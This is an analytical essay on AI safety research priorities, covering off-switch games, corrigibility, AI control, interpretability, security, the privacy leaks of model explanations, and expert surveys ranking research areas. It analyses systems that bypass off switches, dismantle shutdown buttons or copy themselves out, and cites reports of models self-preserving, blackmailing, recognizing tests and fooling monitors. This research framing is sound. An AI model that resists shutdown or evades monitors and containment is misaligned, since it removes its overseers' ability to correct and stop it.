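The dangerous failure occurs when the robot expects the action to be good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Russell in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 90% chance that she will say yes, and the booking would then be worth 45 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should ask, but the advantage is only 0.5.

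Half a unit is a small margin. Suppose Rob sometimes acts on the wrong answer, either because Alice makes a mistake or because a bad line turns her "no" into a "yes", or the reverse. If this happens with probability e, whatever the stakes, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob will book without asking if e is above about 1.2%. He will also book without asking if answering the question is more than half a unit of trouble for Alice.

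Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people are less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. This reduces the robot's incentive to ask less than assuming that mistakes are equally likely at any stakes. They also pointed out that a robot should sometimes ignore the off switch. For example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a system that wrongly treats a competent adult like the toddler would ignore the adult's attempt to switch it off.

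A system that is certain of its own estimate is a clearer case of this. If it is certain that an action is worth +10 and estimates that the human makes a mistake one time in ten, asking is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. Her objection can't change its estimate of the action. If the action is really worth −20, she will try to stop it, and the system will attribute her objection to a mistake. With a human who never makes mistakes, it would be indifferent between asking and acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

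Designers can't solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it then couldn't pick a useful action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available. In their game, the human's decision is the system's only way to learn what she wants. They noted that a system with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

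Even a perfectly rational human isn't enough if the system knows things that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows only which of the two versions the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

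| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses and gets 0. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, old code is worth 1 on average and new code is worth 2.5, because she allows new code only on version 2.0. The overall average rises to 1.75, so both do best when the assistant sometimes runs code without asking her.

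If the assistant could tell the human everything it knows, she could make every decision herself, which would solve the problem. Partial remedies are less reliable. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

The bypass in this example is good for the human, which makes it hard to judge. But from outside, an assistant that skips the question for her benefit looks the same as one with bad goals, so a company that accepted such bypasses would have trouble spotting an assistant with bad goals.

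Neth's other objection is that a system may not value learning what people want. The game assumes that more information never makes a decision worse on average. That holds for a system that maximizes average results and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. It can fail for a system that gives extra weight to the worst case, as designers might well want it to. It can also fail for a system that is unsure it will update correctly, and a realistic system should be unsure, because exact updating takes too much computation.

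### When the goal itself contains an error

All these results still assume that the system is trying to do what is best for the human. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if a programmer makes a mistake in the part of the system that represents her interests.

In his example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and only she knows which. The action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, while a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty system then calculates that the action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes the action whatever she tells it, even if she orders it to shut down. It therefore takes the action when its true value is −50 in 5% of cases (10% × 50%), which lowers her expected payoff by 2.5 units, more than she can gain from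 the rest of the game.

The system's uncertainty about θ doesn't help, because the system is certain about the formula. Carey argues that the theorems therefore can't replace a working shutdown button, which is meant to work when everything else has gone wrong.

Carey then changed the example so that the system had to obey a shutdown order. A careful human could now expect to gain 0.9, because she gets 1 from a working system and can shut down a faulty one before she loses anything. But the shutdown order protects her only if the system can't avoid the situation in which the button operates. When Carey gave the faulty system a way to avoid it, the system did so and the losses returned.

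It is hard to make a system accept shutdown by rewarding it for doing so. If the reward is large, even a system that works properly will shut down and do nothing useful. If the reward only matches what the system expects to gain by continuing, tiny side effects determine what it chooses. For example, it would dismantle the shutdown button if it could gain a little by using the parts for something else.

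These failures violate conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 for a corrigible system, one that accepts correction. It should shut down when told to, have no reason to prevent or trigger the order, and build other systems only if they also obey the order. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to prove that no system maximizing a single reward can meet all five standard conditions in every situation of a broad class. The paper proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the reward for doing the task counts only once the safety rewards are satisfied.

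Carey suggests relying on as little as possible. It is more realistic to hope that programmers can get one small, verified shutdown module right than the system's whole picture of human values. Relying on such a module would move the problem from shaping the system's goals back to limiting its abilities, and engineers would have to make sure the system couldn't bypass the module.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to current AI. Neth points out that nothing in the design of today's large models obviously corresponds to a rule such as "maximize expected utility". The theorems are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting what a commercial model will do. But the worry about shutdown has some experimental support. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says evidence has accumulated that models in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances, try to preserve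 themselves, copy themselves elsewhere or use blackmail.

### Why start with control

People who put control first usually mean control in the narrow sense. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an American non-profit, argued in a 2024 essay that AI companies should make sure their safety measures would hold even if their models were trying to defeat them. For the first AI systems capable enough to transform research, they thought companies could do this without a fundamental breakthrough.

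The main attraction of control is that developers can use it before the other problems are solved. Nobody can yet show that a highly capable model has the right goals, and interpretability may not provide a reliable test for years. A company can still decide which files an agent may open, keep records of what it does and require a person to approve payments. Those measures limit the damage from a deceptive model or an honest one that has misunderstood its instructions.

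The Singapore AI Safety Institute says that monitoring and intervention tools often borrow from cybersecurity and content moderation, are simple to implement, and are already used on nearly all frontier systems, though with varying rigour. This makes progress likely, but also suggests that companies will pay for the basic tools themselves. A public funder would do more good by funding versions that have to work against a model trying to get past them.

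Control might also let researchers make safe use of AI in safety research during a period that may come, when AI systems are capable enough to speed this research up a great deal but not capable enough to escape good limits. If, to use invented numbers, such systems tripled the pace of research and control kept them safe to use for 18 months, researchers would get four and a half years' worth of work done. Each extra month would add three months' worth of research, so better control would be valuable even if everyone knew that it would eventually fail.

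Finally, a monitor might catch a model trying to do harm. If the limits on the model held, the company would have strong evidence of misalignment without a disaster. Amodei argued for interpretability on the grounds that nobody can catch the models "red-handed", but good monitoring could supply some of the same evidence. That evidence would also be more persuasive than theory to other companies and governments deciding whether to slow down.

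### More capable systems

Control may stop working as AI becomes more capable. DARPA says that current methods don't scale well to more complex models or more varied uses. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says that monitors are imperfect and that attackers can fool them. It also says that methods for using weaker systems to oversee stronger ones might not work for AI that is much more capable than people.

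Supporters reply that control is meant to be temporary. They think a company should use it until researchers have a better solution, test how much its limits can withstand, and stop before its models become too capable for them. This plan is reasonable, but it only works if the company notices when it is getting close to that point and is willing to stop. Noticing is harder when models recognize when they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company whose competitors are still going ahead will also be tempted to treat an ambiguous result as a pass.

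John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a different criticism in a 2025 essay. He thinks that most of the danger comes from later, far more capable systems, while control research is mostly about deliberate plotting by early ones. In his view, early systems are more likely to fail by giving researchers convincing but wrong answers about how to align their successors. This can happen without any plotting, so a monitor that looks for sabotage won't catch it.

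The reply is that later systems will be safer if the early period goes well, and sabotage in that period could ruin the research everyone is relying on. Some measures also help against both problems. For example, careful independent review of AI-written research might catch both accidental and deliberate errors. But Wentworth's criticism does weaken the argument about speeding up research. Doing four and a half years of work in 18 months helps very little if nobody can tell which results are right. A plan to use controlled AI for safety research therefore has to include ways of checking the research, and funders should examine these as closely as the limits on the AI.

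### False assurance

Control can also make people feel safer than they are. If monitoring halves the chance of serious harm from each deployment of a model, but the company becomes so confident that it deploys three times as often, the expected harm rises by half. The Singapore AI Safety Institute warns of "safetywashing", in which developers use safety to justify work that has no net safety value. Methods for overseeing very capable systems carry this risk, because companies could use them to build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

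Like Amodei's scan, a monitor becomes less reliable if a developer uses its results to train the model. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, but nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned. One idea is to use overseers that don't pursue goals of their own and only estimate how likely an action is to break the rules. Such an overseer has less reason to collude with the system it checks, but its estimates can still be wrong.

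Supporters can fairly answer that any safety method may create false confidence, including an interpretability scan that finds nothing wrong. Control has the advantage of starting from a pessimistic assumption. A company that assumes its model is hostile and hires people to attack its safeguards is less likely to fool itself than one that assumes its training worked.

Whether control research does more good than harm depends partly on what the company would have done without it. Better limits are almost entirely beneficial if competition means the company will deploy its model anyway. But if its board would otherwise have refused to deploy, a mediocre control plan could make matters worse by giving the board a reason to approve. Funders can't directly observe what the company would have done, but they can pay for the tests to be run by people who have no stake in the release and are free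 to publish what got past the limits.

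## Whether the three aims depend on one another

Many people want transparency, security and control to advance together rather than putting one first. They give two reasons, which sound similar but support different ways of dividing a budget.

Defence in depth means using several imperfect safeguards against the same harm, so that one may catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe it with the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice of cheese and an accident happens only where the holes line up. If failures are independent, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion, compared with 1% for a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

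The other reason is that the aims depend on one another. DARPA's guide to AI Forge ends by claiming that the military and intelligence agencies can depend on AI only if research advances on all three aims. DARPA supports this by describing what each aim contributes, which shows that all three are useful but not that each is indispensable. If DARPA is right, a working safeguard can't make up for a broken one, as it could if the aims were backups for one another.

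### Backups and links in a chain

Suppose a misaligned agent will try to copy itself off a company's servers. An interpretability scan might reveal the plan, a monitor might stop the agent halfway, and a limit on outgoing data might block the copy. With invented failure rates of 30% each, the agent escapes only if all three fail:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

The risk is 2.7%, and halving any one of the failure rates halves it to 1.35%. As the EA Forum's entry on defence in depth points out, this is true whatever that rate was to begin with. The company should therefore spend its next dollar on whichever rate is cheapest to halve, even if that means improving the same safeguard twice in a row.

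*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) reaches a more balanced conclusion about a different set of defences: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough for some people to survive and rebuild. It finds that splitting the budget between all three is usually best. That makes sense if each defence becomes harder to improve as more money goes into it, but the multiplication alone doesn't require it.

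Now suppose a ministry wants an AI agent to pay welfare benefits. The agent is safe only if auditors understand what it does, nobody can tamper with it, and officials can stop it when it goes wrong. Let the chances be 0.5 for transparency and 0.9 each for security and control:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405

Raising transparency from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the result to 0.486, a gain of 0.081. Raising either security or control from 0.9 to 1 lifts it to 0.45, a gain of 0.045. If both improvements cost the same, the ministry should work on transparency, which has the lowest score.

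The advice to fund the weakest aim can be wrong if the aims are backups for one another. If three backups fail independently 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, the chance that all three fail is 1.5%. Taking five percentage points off the best one's failure rate halves that chance to 0.75%, while taking five points off the worst one's only lowers it to 1.35%. A funder therefore has to know whether the aims are backups or links in a chain, where a single failure is enough to cause harm, and the answer depends on the threat.

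### Safeguards that fail together

The figure of 2.7% assumes that the three safeguards fail independently. If they always failed together, the risk would be 30%, the same as with only one safeguard.

Partial overlap is more likely. A dishonest administrator might be able to falsify the scan, switch off the monitor and lift the limit on outgoing data. Say there is a 10% chance of this, and that otherwise each safeguard fails independently about 22% of the time, so that each still fails 30% of the time overall. The risk is then:

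0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³ ≈ 0.11

This is about four times the original estimate, although no single safeguard has become less reliable. Halving one safeguard's independent failure rate now lowers the risk only from 11% to 10.5%, while halving the chance of a dishonest administrator lowers it to about 6%. Commercial pressure could also be a common cause, since a company in a hurry may cut the audit, the monitoring and the security work at the same time.

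Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as models that learn to deceive early in training. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalize from their safety training in dangerous ways. The three techniques that fit most easily into how companies already train models share almost all their weaknesses. Two others, debate (in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge) and representation engineering (which Hendrycks favours), fail under mostly different conditions from each other. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the leading ones.

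They call the analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and other control measures, so it doesn't show how often the three aims would fail together. But a clever deceptive model might fool both an interpretability scan and an AI monitor, while its cleverness would do little to help it send more data than a cable can carry. This gives physical and network security some extra value as a backup.

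### Which dependencies are strict

One aim depends on another if work on it can't succeed without the other. Four such dependencies come up most often, and most of them are narrower than they first appear.

The most familiar argument that control depends on transparency is that people must diagnose a fault before they can correct it, but this is strictly true only of precise corrections. DARPA separates the two tasks, with interpretability tracing an agent's logic and control correcting the agent while it runs. An engineer who wants to suppress the internal pattern behind a bad habit has to find the pattern first, but an operator who sees an agent sending the wrong messages can take away its email access without knowing the cause. She does need to see the behaviour, like the operator in the control theory example, who couldn't correct a fault that her display didn't show. Diagnosis can also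 come afterwards, when it helps to prevent a repeat. DARPA wants interpretability tools to suggest testable causes once a monitor has detected something wrong.

Explanations of past events depend more strictly on security. Suppose an agent that manages a warehouse misreads a delivery note in March and the shelves are empty in June. If anyone, including the agent, could have altered the March log, investigators may produce a convincing account of something that never happened. DARPA therefore wants verifiable records of a system's interactions. Researchers who study a model in their own laboratory need less security because they can repeat the experiment. They still have to know that they are studying the version in use, since an explanation of last month's model may be false of this month's.

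Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitors, so the weights must be protected for those controls to work against thieves. Controlling the model in other situations doesn't require protected weights. A company with poor security can still limit its own agents and refuse dangerous requests from ordinary customers. Some safeguards also remain after the weights leak. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says that filtering dangerous material from the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to strip from a model after release. Security must come first where theft is the main route to harm, but a company can do useful control work before it can prevent theft.

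Containment is better described as an overlap between control and security than as a dependency. DARPA lists sandboxes under control, but it wants them "secure-by-construction" and takes their main assumption, that nothing inside is trustworthy, from computer security. A sandbox with a hole in its software won't hold an agent that is good at hacking, so containment strictly requires secure software. The sandbox doesn't have to stop spies from copying the weights, and it needs adversarial robustness only if an AI model decides what may leave the sandbox, because the agent might then jailbreak that model.

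In each case, a project in one area needs a particular piece of another. This is a weaker claim than DARPA's "only", and easier for a funder to act on. For example, a grant for investigating agents' failures could include money for tamper-proof logs without the funder having to expand security research as a whole.

### When explanations leak

The aims can also conflict. A hospital that explains its model's decisions to patients may also reveal information that helps an attacker.

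Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations of a model's answers reveal that a person's record was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive, because a record in a data set of hospital patients means the person was in hospital. The researchers studied explanations based on gradients, which show how much a small change in each part of the input would change the answer. With models trained on shopping histories and on Texas hospital stays, the explanations let them pick out training records more often than guessing would. With image data and two data sets with few features, the explanations gave no useful advantage.

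Two other results make the conflict look smaller. Explanations didn't help an attacker who could already see how large the model's error was on a record. Explanations averaged over many slightly altered inputs didn't leak detectably, although Shokri and colleagues warn that the altered inputs can be unlike real data, which may make the explanation less accurate. But the worst leaks came from explanations that justify a decision by showing the training examples behind it. These display private records, and for data with many features an attacker could recover almost the whole data set. Members of minorities were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to influence more decisions.

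An explanation of a model's outputs can also reveal the model itself. If a bank scores applicants as 3 × income − 2 × debt and tells them that income counts for 3 and debt for −2, it has published its model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) tested this on neural networks in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. To copy a small network that reads handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, they needed 10 queries with gradient explanations and 1,000 without. For two larger image networks, explanations reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. The smaller reduction is some reason to doubt that explanations would let anyone copy a frontier language model, though they did not test one.

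Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use a model's explanations and found no type of explanation that is always unsafe and no defence that always works. A company that stops giving explanations may still be vulnerable, because attackers can sometimes construct their own from the model's answers. But many of the studies changed other parts of the attack when they added explanations, so it is often unclear how much the explanations contributed.

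Replacing a complex model with a simpler one that people can read doesn't necessarily protect privacy. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another review, describes a study by Naretto and colleagues in which readable models revealed their training records more than opaque ones did. A more promising defence is differential privacy, which adds enough noise that no single person's record makes much difference to the output. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes earlier work that applied differential privacy to explanations.

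These leaks mostly matter when explanations reach outsiders. If Anthropic studies Claude's internals and keeps the results to itself, an attacker learns nothing from them unless he steals them. The evidence therefore shows a conflict between security and giving explanations to customers or the public, but it gives little reason to cut research on how models work inside.

### Disclosure and secrecy

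Disclosing how a company tests and protects its models might also help attackers. The classic reply is Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Shokri and colleagues follow it when they assume that an attacker knows how the developer designed and trained the model.

The principle is persuasive for protecting weights. A company should be able to publish its rules for access without publishing its passwords, and if the rules work only while they are secret, a single employee can defeat them by revealing them. The principle is less reassuring about filters against jailbreaks, because nobody has built one that withstands every attacker who studies it. It is a good standard for designers, but publishing an unfixed flaw can still do harm. Outside reviewers can report such a flaw privately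 and publish it after the repair.

Whether a disclosure is worth the loss of security also depends on which aim is weakest. In the ministry's case, suppose that publishing more raises transparency from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers security from 0.9 to 0.8. The chance of safety still rises, from 0.405 to 0.432. If security had started at 0.5 and transparency at 0.9, the same changes of 0.1 would have lowered the chance of safety from 0.405 to 0.36.

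In the other direction, tight security shuts out people who might find problems. Some of RAND's experts wanted only a few dozen people to have access to a model's weights, which would exclude nearly every independent scientist. The Singapore AI Safety Institute wants research on secure ways for outsiders to test models, and lists this among the needs common to every area of AI policy it covers. An auditor might work inside an AI company's isolated network and take out only a report. That could suit a few auditors with a fixed list of tests, but it would be much less useful to a doctoral student with an unusual idea and no contacts at the company.

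### Open weights

That student will probably use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Nanda used one, Qwen, when he checked Anthropic's Jacobian lens. Open weights let researchers look inside a model, change it and publish what they find without asking its developer.

The developer also gives up oversight, because it can't see what people do with their copies or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Nobody can yet guarantee that a safeguard will stay in place whatever the user does. Thinking Machines Lab has released open-weight models itself, but its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) concedes that built-in safeguards may not survive further training, whether someone removes them on purpose or weakens them by accident. The company is offering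 researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its Tinker service to work on such problems.

The danger of releasing a model depends mainly on what it lets people do that they couldn't do already. If equally capable models are already public, one more adds little danger and may still be useful for research. The first open model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon would add serious danger, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute thinks some developers are close to releasing one.

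Open models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Interpretability researchers can therefore do much of their work on nearly up-to-date models, without anyone publishing the most capable one. They might miss behaviours that appear only in the most capable models, so supervised access to closed models is worth the trouble for studying those behaviours.

### Work that serves two aims

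Some research makes progress on two aims at once. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues trained image models to withstand small hostile changes to images. The gradients of ordinary models look like noise to a person, but those of the robust models picked out recognizable features such as edges. Training for security also produced some transparency, though the robust models were less accurate on normal images. As with saliency maps, a picture that makes sense to people still needs a separate test of whether it is faithful to the model.

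Transparency can help control in the same way. According to Dung and Mai, researchers can use representation engineering to train a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it heads towards harmful output. This could limit misuse as well as misalignment. They also warn that such training might teach a model to deceive more effectively, so developers who use it need another way to check the result.

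### Alignment or resilience first

Others would start with alignment, which is outside the three aims. They argue that transparency and control matter so much because a system might have the wrong goals. If developers could reliably give it the right goals, they would have fewer plots to detect and fewer agents to contain. Wentworth's criticism of control supports this view, since he thinks the greatest danger comes from later systems that early limits won't hold. Dung and Mai don't rank alignment above the three aims, but they consider how models generalize from alignment training to be one of the most pressing problems in AI safety.

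Putting alignment first would not remove the need for security or transparency. An aligned model still needs protection from a thief who can retrain it. Developers also need some way to know that alignment has worked. They could align a model without transparency, by luck or good design, but if tests of behaviour can't expose a deceptive model, they would have no good grounds for confidence that they had succeeded.

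Supporters of societal resilience assume that some safeguards will fail. The Singapore AI Safety Institute made resilience a separate pillar, without ranking it above the others, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was insufficient. Its proposals include patching vulnerable software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whether the attacker stole, downloaded or built the model. They are also good backups because they fail for different reasons from safeguards inside a model.

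The case for resilience is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them, and for attacks that society can detect and survive. It is much weaker for a loss of control. Faster patches might slow a system that was spreading between computers, but they wouldn't restore people's ability to stop it.

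## Which aim is most tractable

A funder who considers all three aims useful still has to ask where the next grant would produce the most progress. Some researchers have asked specialists this question, and others have proved limits on what any method could achieve.

The most direct survey is by O'Brien and colleagues, who listed 105 areas of technical research in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people whose papers they had cited as examples of work in those areas, and 53 took part between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, producing 546 assessments, or about five per area.

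Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into use "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra, targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's challenges.

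The score for an area is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the maximum is 25. Nine people rated the oversight and monitoring of language-model agents:

4.67 × 4.22 = 19.70

That was the fourth-highest score among the 76 areas with at least three ratings on both questions. Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first with 21.25, but only three people rated its importance, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have come third.

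Nine of the top 15 areas were about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, while theoretical work on how networks learn came last. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. This is less encouraging given that respondents chose which fields to rate and most had probably been invited because they worked in them.

### Important areas that $10 million won't solve

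O'Brien and colleagues count eight areas that respondents thought very important but much less tractable, and say that all eight are either applied security engineering or deep understanding of models. This result matters most for comparing the three aims.

Six of the eight areas are about security: control of access to weights, the security of suppliers' hardware and software, encryption keys, models that copy themselves to outside systems, poisoned data or altered models, and confidential computing (hardware that keeps weights and data private while a chip is using them). The other two are working out how language models reason and eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal information it has but does not report. The table behind this finding also lists a ninth area, training AI systems with help from weaker ones, which fits neither group.

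Most of these scores mean that specialists were unsure whether $10 million would achieve much in two years, so "not tractable" is too strong a label. Only two of the eight areas, access control and self-copying, averaged below the neutral score of 3, both at 2.75. Research on how models reason scored 3.5 for tractability and a perfect 5 for importance, so it also made the list of the 15 most promising areas.

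The low scores for security are compatible with the claim that engineers already know how to do much of the work, because a company may know how to rebuild its network and still need far more than $10 million to do it. Security can therefore be very tractable for a company's chief executive but much less so for a research funder.

### Comparing the aims

The survey had no category for control. It put protocols for controlling untrusted models under robustness, and agent monitoring under a category about agents. The table below regroups the most relevant areas by aim, with the number of raters in brackets.

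| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | | | |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| Safety of giving agents particular tools | 4.11 (9) | 3.89 (9) | 15.99 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 11.00 |
| **Transparency** | | | |
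| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Documentation, auditing tools and reporting | 4.13 (8) | 3.63 (8) | 14.95 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| Explaining particular outputs | 4.00 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 13.71 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| **Security: adversarial robustness** | | | |
| Poisoned data and hidden behaviours | 3.75 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 14.06 |
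| Jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 |
| Small hostile changes to inputs | 3.25 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 9.75 |
| **Security: models and hardware** | | | |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |
| Weight security and keys | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.63 |
| Data centre security | 4.14 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 14.20 |
| Supply chains | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
| Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

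Control looks the most tractable, since its first three areas average 4.12 in the survey, compared with 3.46 for the seven areas on interpretability and transparency, 3.33 for the three on adversarial robustness, and 3.25 for the 13 on cybersecurity and hardware.

But control's lead depends on what counts as control. The average falls to 3.78 if preventing self-copying is included. It falls to 3.42, slightly below transparency, if two areas that fit older meanings of the word are also included: limiting a model's harmful abilities during training (2.80) and applying control theory (2.60). The survey therefore supports monitoring and containing agents much more clearly than it supports control in general.

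The differences within an aim are also larger than most of the differences between aims. In transparency, testing and applying existing interpretability methods scored 4.00, while finding features and circuits (the small parts of a network that do particular jobs) scored 3.17. In security, measuring the cyber threat from advanced models scored 4.25, one point more than protecting their weights. In both aims, specialists expected $10 million to achieve more in testing or measurement than in the harder work of understanding or protecting a model. A funder with that amount would probably learn more from these comparisons than from the averages.

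### What so few raters can show

Where only four people rated an area, one person changing an answer by one point moves the average by a quarter of a point. Chance can also shift the averages of the larger groups considerably. Agent monitoring is 1.05 points ahead of feature and circuit analysis on tractability. If the raters were random samples of specialists, the standard error of that gap (roughly how far chance typically moves it) would be about 0.64, so the gap could easily be partly due to chance.

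The raters were the one in ten who replied, not a random sample. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own research. Of those who described their background, 84% were specialists in machine learning or computing more generally, and only one worked mainly for a government. People who run secure data centres might have rated the security areas quite differently.

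Choosing raters by specialism also makes scores harder to compare across categories. Mostly different people gave interpretability a 4 and access control a 2.75, and one group may be more generous than the other. Comparisons within a category are safer. All five robustness areas had exactly four raters, probably the same four, who gave the control of untrusted models 4.25 and defences against jailbreaks 3.25. The scores therefore support ranking control above jailbreak defences in tractability more strongly than they support any ranking of control against interpretability.

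Agent monitoring and the validation of interpretability methods were among the five areas raters disagreed about least. Feature and circuit analysis drew the second most disagreement, and data centre security the third most. An average rating near 3 can come from a split between people who expect a breakthrough and people who expect nothing, and a funder might reasonably treat such an area as a gamble rather than a mediocre investment.

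The survey gives hardly any guidance on official audits and other forms of accountability, because all four areas in that category dropped out when too few people rated them. The survey also closed before much of the recent work on all three aims, such as Anthropic's Jacobian lens.

### A larger budget or a longer horizon

Some research produces nothing until spending on it reaches a minimum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two problems are equally important. The first $10 million spent on agent monitors solves 10% of one problem, and each doubling of the budget solves another 5%. A working tamper-resistant chip enclosure costs $60 million and solves 40% of the other problem, but spending less than that solves none of it.

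Which aim should come first depends on the budget, even when the science is the same. A donor with $10 million should choose the monitors, because the same money spent on the enclosure would achieve nothing. A government with $80 million could solve 25% of the monitoring problem by spending it all on monitors. It would do better to spend $60 million on the enclosure and $20 million on monitors, which would solve 40% of the enclosure problem and 15% of the monitoring problem.

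A longer horizon can have the same effect. If the enclosure takes four years to design and build, it scores zero when the question covers only the next two years, whatever the budget.

For budgets under $10 million over two years, O'Brien and colleagues recommend funding independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI systems, and test environments for groups of agents. For larger budgets over two to five years, they recommend funding supply chain security, confidential computing and similar work. They did not ask respondents how tractable each area would be with more money, so the second recommendation is their own inference.

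The argument is more convincing for security engineering than for deep understanding. Companies can buy much of what security needs, such as hardware, buildings and engineers' time. Nobody knows what to buy to find out everything a model has learned, and Google DeepMind gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks despite having far more than $10 million. For deep understanding, a longer horizon might help more than a larger budget, because researchers would have time to try ideas that fail.

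More money also wouldn't immediately increase the number of experienced people. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, a forum post about unsolved problems in protecting AI systems, argues that the main obstacle to work on those problems is a shortage of people with relevant experience, including in security. If that is right, a sudden $100 million might mostly raise salaries, and a funder would do better to spend part of it on training people several years before they are needed.

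AI Forge gives small one-year awards, so it is even less suited to slow and expensive work than the grant in the survey's question. Its format is better suited to monitoring, evaluation and tests of existing interpretability methods, whatever its organizers think is most important.

### Security priorities in 2026

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a newer survey that covers only security, but uses the word broadly enough to include some control. The researchers worked mainly at Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, and at RAND. They invited 30 experts to initial interviews and spoke to five, and these interviews helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed further projects and rated the importance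 of each one, and the final list had 68. Seven other experts rated how much work each project would take, and the researchers counted how many serious efforts already existed.

The researchers combined the three numbers:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Suppose a project has an importance of 40 and an effort of 10, and four teams are already working on it. Its cost-effectiveness is 40 ÷ (10 × 5) = 0.8. If nobody were working on it, the result would be 4. The formula assumes that a fifth team gets credit for a fifth of the value, which is a crude way to measure neglectedness. It counts a team of three the same as a team of 300, and it doesn't account for teams that are building different parts of the same thing.

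The most important projects were mostly very different from the most cost-effective ones.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Rules governing what AI agents may access and do | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Proof that a system can't take certain actions | 35.20 | 0.03 |
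| Specifications for top-level attack tests | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Plans for responding to incidents | 11.50 | 1.00 |
| Public collection of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

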